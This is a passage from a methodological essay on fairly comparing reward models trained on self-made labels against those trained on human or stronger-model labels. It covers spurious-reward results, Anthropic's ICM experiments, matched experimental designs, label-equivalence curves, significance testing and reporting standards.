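A model's improvement after reinforcement learning can also be poor evidence that the reward was good. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama. The researchers argued that training had brought out behaviors the Qwen model already had, such as reasoning in code.

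In a reply, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test problems during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, they found that only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. The two accounts disagree about what the training drew out of the model, but under either one, a large gain for Qwen on an old mathematics test is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

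Understated baselines add to the problem. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu pointed out that several papers on reinforcement learning reported baseline scores well below those others had measured for the same models. Part of the gain over such a low baseline may come only from learning the answer format, as with the random labels Shrivastava and colleagues tested.

This matters for self-training because much of the evidence comes from the vulnerable setting. Wen and colleagues note that several other label-free methods from the same period focused on mathematics or coding and used particular Qwen models. Fan and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable because they trained Llama policies and one of their controls was a reward model with an untrained scoring layer. Any gain over that control must come from what the reward model learned, whereas a gain over the original policy could have other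 causes.

### The Claude assistants

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the most ambitious practical test of self-made labels, training chat assistants with reward models built on ICM's labels. They did this twice, and their claim changed between the two versions of their paper.

In the 2025 version, the reward models were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The one trained on ICM's labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for the one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The team used each to train a policy for 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, and the policy trained with ICM's labels won 60% of direct comparisons. Wen and colleagues concluded that both the reward model and the policy had outperformed their human-supervised counterparts.

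Both policies were far from finished products. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had trained for much longer and on much more data, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised policy. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 60% win rate between the two policies corresponds to a difference in quality of 0.41, and the 92% win rate corresponds to 2.44. Changing the source of the labels therefore made about a sixth as much difference as the gap between the human-supervised policy and the released model. A small advantage early in training might grow, shrink or reverse later.

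The 2026 version uses Claude 4 Sonnet and makes a weaker claim. The assistant trained with self-made labels improved faster during reinforcement learning and matched the human-supervised assistant on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. This result does not show that the earlier one was wrong, since the seed and the evaluator both changed. It fits the finding that Sonnet learned more than Haiku from good human labels, particularly on hard chat and mathematics.

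Which reward model does better on average depends on the mix of tasks. Someone building a coding assistant would conclude from the same results that human labels work better, while someone building a general chatbot might conclude that self-made labels do.

In both versions, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model. The 2025 version used the one that trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 2026 version used Claude 4 Opus's. This could bias the result in either direction. The evaluator would tend to favour the human-supervised reward model if it learned from similar human labels. It could favour the self-made labels, which come entirely from Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained preferences, if it shares those preferences because Anthropic pretrained both models on similar text.

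I put more weight on the mathematics and coding results because tests and known answers could confirm them. The self-labelled assistant's advantage is in chat and safety, where quality is more subjective and, going by the work on preference leakage, a related judge is less trustworthy. A few hundred blind human comparisons would help settle the matter.

### Errors the reward model shares with the policy

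A self-trained reward model might also do well on a benchmark but badly in training because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained model. If that pretrained model has learned something false, the policy will state it and the reward model will score it highly. Human labels can correct the reward model's error, but labels it generates for itself will probably repeat it.

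A benchmark may not reveal this, because its answers come from many models with different weaknesses. Suppose 10% of the wrong answers in a benchmark reflect false beliefs that the self-trained reward model shares, compared with 40% of the policy's own wrong answers. These percentages and the accuracies below are invented.

| | Self-trained | Externally supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with an ordinary mistake | 90% | 80% |
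| Pairs with a shared false belief | 10% | 80% |
| Benchmark (10% shared) | 82% | 80% |
| Policy's own answers (40% shared) | 58% | 80% |

The self-trained model scores 2 points higher on the benchmark but 22 points lower in use. Reinforcement learning would widen this gap, because the policy stops making the mistakes that the reward model catches, and more of the remaining mistakes come from false beliefs that the two share. Once half of the ordinary mistakes are gone, the self-trained model is right on only 44% of the remaining pairs, which is worse than guessing.

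How often this happens is an open question. Research on preference leakage provides indirect evidence that judges favour models trained on the output of a model related to the judge. Li and colleagues' captioning experiment provides more direct evidence. A reward model trained on artificial errors ranked the policy's real errors poorly, and labels on the policy's own outputs fixed much of the problem. But those labels came from outside checks, and the experiment did not test whether the original reward model made the same factual mistakes as the policy.

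Externally supervised reward models also inherit weaknesses from their base models. A Llama reward model trained on human preferences will still share many of a Llama policy's blind spots, because no set of labels covers them all. In Fan and colleagues' training experiment, the policies and the externally supervised Skywork reward models all came from Llama, while the web-document reward model came from Qwen. If shared errors matter, they would have put the Skywork models at a disadvantage.

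## How to design and report a fair comparison

Testing whether a model's own labels can replace labels from people or a stronger model requires training the same seed model several times and changing only the labels. Some published comparisons need only one or two more training runs to do this. The study can also list the best available reward models, whatever their training data, for readers who just want to pick one.

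### One seed and six sets of labels

Suppose an experimenter has an 8-billion-parameter seed model and 10,000 prompts, each with two answers. Every version of the reward model starts from these and takes the same form, either a judge or a scalar model. The labels come from six sources.

| Labels | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| None (the seed, prompted as a judge) | What the seed can already do |
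| Random | How much comes from learning the form of the task |
| Self-made | What self-training adds |
| One human vote per pair | What cheap annotation adds |
| Majority of several human votes | What careful annotation adds |
| A stronger model's verdicts | What distillation adds |

In their prompting experiments, Canavan and colleagues tested the same model under four conditions: with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, with examples it had labelled itself, and with correctly labelled examples.

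Collecting five votes on each of 10,000 pairs takes five times as much labeling as collecting one vote on each, so the experimenter should add a run with five votes on each of 2,000 pairs, which uses the same 10,000 votes as the single-vote run.

Some methods, such as the one in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, construct pairs of responses so that the preferred one is already known. The experimenter can also pay annotators to label these pairs. If reward models trained on the human labels and the constructed labels score the same, and both score higher than a model trained on human labels for ordinary pairs, the method's advantage comes from its pairs rather than its labels.

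Filters should run before labelling wherever possible. For example, the experimenter can drop every pair on which the seed model gives the same verdict eight times, whether or not the verdict is right. Rejection sampling, which keeps only reasoning that ends in the labelled verdict, has to run after labelling and will drop different pairs for each label source. The experimenter should report how many pairs remain for each source and repeat the training with equal numbers of pairs.

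Self-training also uses computing time to produce labels. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, sampling 15 judgments for each of 20,582 prompts produces about 309,000 judgments per round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured accuracy but not computing costs. It makes sense to equalise training computation and report labelling computation separately, so that developers can compare the price of labelling with annotators' wages.

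### Equal tuning effort

Using identical training settings for every label source can make the comparison unfair. A learning rate that suits clean human labels may be too high for noisy labels generated by the model itself, and a self-training method may have settings that supervised training lacks, such as a confidence threshold. The experimenter should put the same effort into tuning for each label source and let the settings differ.

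The best precedent comes from image recognition. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The researchers used the same neural network and ran 1,000 tuning trials for every method, including a baseline that learned from the labelled images alone. They then simplified the settings but still let the learning rate and a few others vary between methods.

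Unlabelled images helped less in the matched test. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an earlier paper had reported that one method cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels. In the matched test, the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%. The gain fell from 22.5 percentage points to 3.9, and about four-fifths of this fall came from the better baseline. The rest came from the method doing worse in the new implementation, so a shared set-up can also put a method at a disadvantage.

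Changing the network reduced error about as much as using unlabelled images. A larger network with strong safeguards against overfitting reached 13.4% error when trained on only the 4,000 labelled images, close to the 13.13% that the best semi-supervised method reached on the standard network.

Oliver and colleagues also tried a baseline that researchers often omit, which was to train the standard network on ImageNet, a much larger labelled set, before fine-tuning it on the 4,000 labels. The error fell to 12.09%, and it was still 12.91% after they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10. The same approach failed for photographs of house numbers, which look little like ImageNet images. For reward models, the equivalent is to train the seed on free public preference data from a related task. A developer should try this before paying for annotation or building a self-training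 system.

The analogy with reward models is imperfect. Most of these networks started from random weights, so they had no seed model that could carry earlier supervision. People also often disagree about which answer is better, but rarely about whether a photograph shows a frog. Finally, running 1,000 tuning trials with a 70-billion-parameter judge is impractical, and ten or twenty for each label source would be more realistic.

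Tuning uses labels too. Oliver and colleagues point out that many studies of the house-number photographs trained on 1,000 labels but tuned on a validation set of about 7,000. A developer with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. In a reward-model study, labels used for tuning should count towards the label budget, and every version should be tuned on the same small set. With 100 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out bad settings but too large to distinguish between good ones. To claim that self-training needs no labels, the experimenter has to choose its settings without them, for example by measuring how often the judge prefers the same answer when the order is reversed.

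### Crossing labels with training techniques

Many self-training papers introduce a new training technique along with the self-made labels. To separate their effects, the experimenter needs to train on both human and self-made labels, each with and without the technique, for a total of four runs. The ConsistRM experiments did not include a run with human labels and the critique reward, so the reward may explain the method's one-point lead with Qwen3-8B. Liang and colleagues report larger leads over human labels on CodePrefBench, a test of preferences between pieces of code (4.5 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 with the 8-billion-parameter one), but there too only ConsistRM has the critique reward.

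A technique may not help equally with every kind of label, so an experimenter needs the fourth run to measure the difference. For example, a reward for consistent critiques might help more when the labels are noisy, because it gives the model a second signal, or it might help less, because it reinforces the model's existing judgments.

### How many labels self-training is worth

An accuracy gain is easier to price when it is converted into human labels. The experimenter can plot the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels against the number of labels used. The number at which the curve reaches the self-trained model's score is the self-trained model's label equivalent.

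This reading can be quite uncertain, as He and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B show. Self-training from 43,750 human labels scored 84.19% on RewardBench, while training on human labels alone scored 83.72% with 175,000 labels and 86.21% with 700,000. If each doubling of the human labels adds the same gain, reaching 84.19% takes about 227,000 labels, so self-training replaced about 183,000. If accuracy instead rises linearly with the number of labels, reaching 84.19% takes 274,000. More measurements between 175,000 and 700,000 labels would settle which estimate is closer.

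The curve's flatness causes a bigger problem. If the gain per doubling is constant between neighbouring measurements, a self-trained score one point higher would be worth about 397,000 labels. A score one point lower would be worth about 167,000, because the curve is steeper between 43,750 and 175,000 pairs, where it rises about 7.4 points per doubling instead of 1.2. Ordinary noise in the score can therefore make the highest estimate more than twice the lowest. Authors should give the label equivalent as a range, and if the self-trained model scores above the whole curve, they can claim only that it is worth more than the largest number of labels tested. They also need separate curves for single and majority votes, since the two differ in price and quality.

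A comparison should plot performance against the amount of unlabelled data, because one of self-training's main advantages is that unlabelled prompts are easy to collect. When Oliver and colleagues gave their methods more unlabelled photographs of house numbers, performance levelled off at around 80,000 images. With pseudo-labelling, the method closest to training a reward model on its own labels, performance seemed to get slightly worse as the number grew. Adding unlabelled images from classes the network was not being trained to recognise could make it perform worse than using no unlabelled images, though the team did not retune the settings for that test. A reward-model study could check for the same effect by taking some of its unlabelled prompts from a different source.

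### Two tables for two decisions

The matched results belong in one table and the best available systems in another. In an invented example, a team self-trains an 8-billion-parameter judge with an added reward for consistent critiques. The judge scores 84% and comes last in the table of best available systems.

| Reward model | Seed | Outside labels after the seed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial judge | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 91.0 |
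| Public scalar model | 70B, instruction-tuned | 2 million, from people and models | 89.0 |
| Self-trained judge | 8B, instruction-tuned | None | 84.0 |

In the matched table, every row has the same 8-billion-parameter seed and the same 10,000 pairs.

| Labels | Standard training | With critique reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | not applicable |
| Random | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Self-made | 82.5 | 84.0 |
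| One human vote | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| Majority of five human votes | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Stronger model | 83.5 | 85.0 |

A developer who needs an accurate reward model now should choose one of the other two systems if the price and licence are acceptable. The 7-point gap to the commercial judge matters for that decision, but it doesn't mean the self-made labels failed.

The matched table is the relevant one for a developer who has to train this small judge, perhaps to keep running costs low. Single human votes are not worth buying, because training on them works about as well as training on labels the model makes itself. Five votes per pair would add roughly 2 points but require 50,000 annotations, and a stronger model's labels would add 1 point for the price of running that model. If the team had left out the critique reward when training on single votes, it would have reported a 1.6-point lead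 for self-training (84.0 against 82.4) that was due entirely to the critique reward.

### Rules for declaring data

Separate tables only help if everyone agrees on what counts as outside data. This became a problem for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, when entrants began to train on other collections of images. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, responded with six categories of entry. One was for unsupervised methods, and the other five differed in whether entrants could use people's names to build extra training pairs, whether they could use outside data, and whether that data could include identity labels.

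Several of the rules would suit reward models. An eye detector or other tool trained on outside data counted as outside data itself. The label-free categories excluded unlabelled video of faces, because following a face from frame to frame yields pairs known to show the same person. The equivalent for reward models might be forum threads with vote counts, which contain preference labels even if nobody has extracted them.

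The definition of "unsupervised" was strict. It excluded methods that set their threshold using the fact that about half the pairs in the benchmark matched, and methods that tuned only the threshold on labelled pairs. The unsupervised probes that Canavan and colleagues tested would not meet this definition either. The team chose which layer of the model to read by how well one probe did on mathematics problems. For each probe, they also took "true" to be whichever end of the scale gave the better score. This second choice uses only one bit of information, but it turns a score of 0.3 into 0.7.

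The rules would not work for the seed model if applied literally to reward models. Huang and Learned-Miller made an exception for general-purpose image tools, including those tuned on outside photographs, as long as they weren't built for faces. They reserved the right to judge unclear cases. Every reward model needs a similar exception, because its seed was trained on a vast amount of human text. A seed with only pretraining might pass as a general-purpose tool, but one with post-training on human preferences would not, because that step already trained it for the task. A reward-model table therefore needs a column describing the seed as well as a category for the entry.

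Machine-translation contests have tried simpler restrictions. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) divides its general contest into a constrained track, whose systems compete only with each other, and an unconstrained track, whose systems compete with everybody. Under the rules of WMT (2026), constrained entrants may use any training data and models whose licences let them release the finished weights, and they must describe their tools and training sets in a paper. This restriction keeps the track open, but it doesn't make the entries equal, because they can start from different models and learn from different data.

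Other WMT contests fix the starting model, which is closer to a matched design. In the constrained track of WMT's model-compression task, every entry must derive from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, including any student model trained by distillation. In ACL's *WMT 2026 Shared Task on Multitask LLMs with Limited Resources* (2026), all entrants adapt the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to five tasks. But entrants still change their data and methods together, so the results can identify a good system but not which change made it good.

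The safest rule is to list every model involved in producing the training data, because even a simple size limit can be ambiguous when a system uses more than one model. In 2025, constrained translation models could have at most 20 billion parameters. Korenčić (2025), in *question regarding the restricted models' sizes*, asked the organisers whether this limit applied to each model or to the total when an entry used several, and the organiser who replied said there was no easy answer. The same question arises for self-trained reward models that rely on a helper, such as ConsistRM's embedding model or the Mixtral model that wrote the first reasoning in *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

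### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark is a sample of possible test items, and a different sample would give a different score. For a judge that is right on 88% of RewardBench's 2,985 items, with every item weighted equally, the standard error is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 2,985) = 0.006, or about 0.6 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either side of the score, so a half-point lead, or 15 items, is weak evidence on its own.

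Oliver and colleagues used a more cautious formula, which holds at any accuracy, to estimate that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 items. At 88% accuracy, the usual approximation gives about 4,100, which is still more than RewardBench contains.

Comparing two models on the same items can give a more precise answer, because the items that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Suppose only the self-trained judge is right on 158 items and only the supervised judge is right on 143. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time. If the split were 30 to 15, the lead would still be 15 items, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. It requires both judges' results on each item, which authors should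 publish along with the averages.

Even a paired comparison can be too noisy if the test set is small. Oliver and colleagues compared methods on the same small validation sets and found that the noise was larger than the differences between the methods.

If two judges disagree on 10% of the items, an experimenter needs about 15,000 items to detect a half-point difference and 3,800 for a one-point difference. The same disagreement rate limits claims that a self-trained model "matches" a supervised one, because an exact tie on 2,985 items is still consistent with a true difference of up to 1.1 points in either direction. Authors who want to claim a match should state in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin.

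Because RewardBench weights its four groups equally, an item in a small group counts for more than an item in a large one. The standard error should reflect this:

standard error of the average = ¼ × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² + SE₄²)

The effect depends on the group sizes. If three groups had 100 items each, the fourth had the remaining 2,685, and accuracy were 88% in every group, the standard error would rise from 0.6 points to 1.4. For a paired comparison, the experimenter calculates the difference and its standard error within each group before combining them. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't double the number of items, because the two verdicts concern the same answers.

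This section has so far treated the two models as fixed, but retraining a model with a different random seed for the order of the examples also changes its score. Adding test items does not measure this variation; repeated training runs do. Wang and colleagues list a single random seed in their training settings, and Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, a lead must exceed 2.3 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level on a standard t-test with three runs per label source, 1.5 points with five, and 0.9 points with ten.

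Each repetition of the experiment should generate the self-made labels again, because repeating only the final training leaves out the variation between sets of labels. For the same reason, each human-label run should draw a new sample of annotations if enough are available. The final confidence interval should cover variation across both runs and test items, which the experimenter can estimate by repeatedly resampling the two together.

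### Cost and secrecy

A full study takes 70 training runs. Comparing five sets of labels under two training techniques, with five runs of each combination, takes 50, and testing human labels at four more budgets with one technique takes another 20. An experimenter can get most of the value from 12 runs by comparing human and self-made labels, with and without the new technique, and running each combination three times. That is enough to detect a large difference and to show whether the technique or the labels produced it.

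The missing run would have been feasible for many published studies. Liang and colleagues did all their experiments with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on one server with eight graphics processors, so training on human labels with the critique reward would have needed no extra hardware. Researchers working with much larger models can run the whole design on a small seed model and repeat only the most important comparisons on the large one. The repeat is necessary because larger models may learn more from good human labels, as Claude 4 Sonnet did compared with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

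Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so their models can't serve as matched comparators, but they still belong in the unrestricted table. When Huang and Learned-Miller could not tell what data an entry had used, their options were to ask its authors, place it in the most permissive category or leave it out. The equivalent for a reward model is to list its data as "undisclosed", which does not mean "none". A commercial model can also supply the stronger-model labels in a matched comparison, because the experimenter needs only its verdicts. The result will show how useful those labels are, but not how much human data went into them.

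### What to report

Most of this information fits in one table, which authors can fill in for each reward model they compare.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Seed | Name and version, type of post-training, any known teacher model |
| Prompts and answers | Sources, number of pairs before and after filtering, whether filters used labels |
| Labels | Source, number of pairs, votes per pair |
| Helper models | Every other model that wrote, sorted, scored or labelled training data |
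| Training | Form of reward model, added techniques, number of rounds |
| Tuning | Trials per label source, labels used, rule for choosing the checkpoint |
| Computation | Labelling, training, and votes per verdict at test time |
| Results | Score for each run and each group of items, item-level verdicts, confidence interval for the paired difference |
| Unknowns | "Undisclosed" wherever the information is missing |
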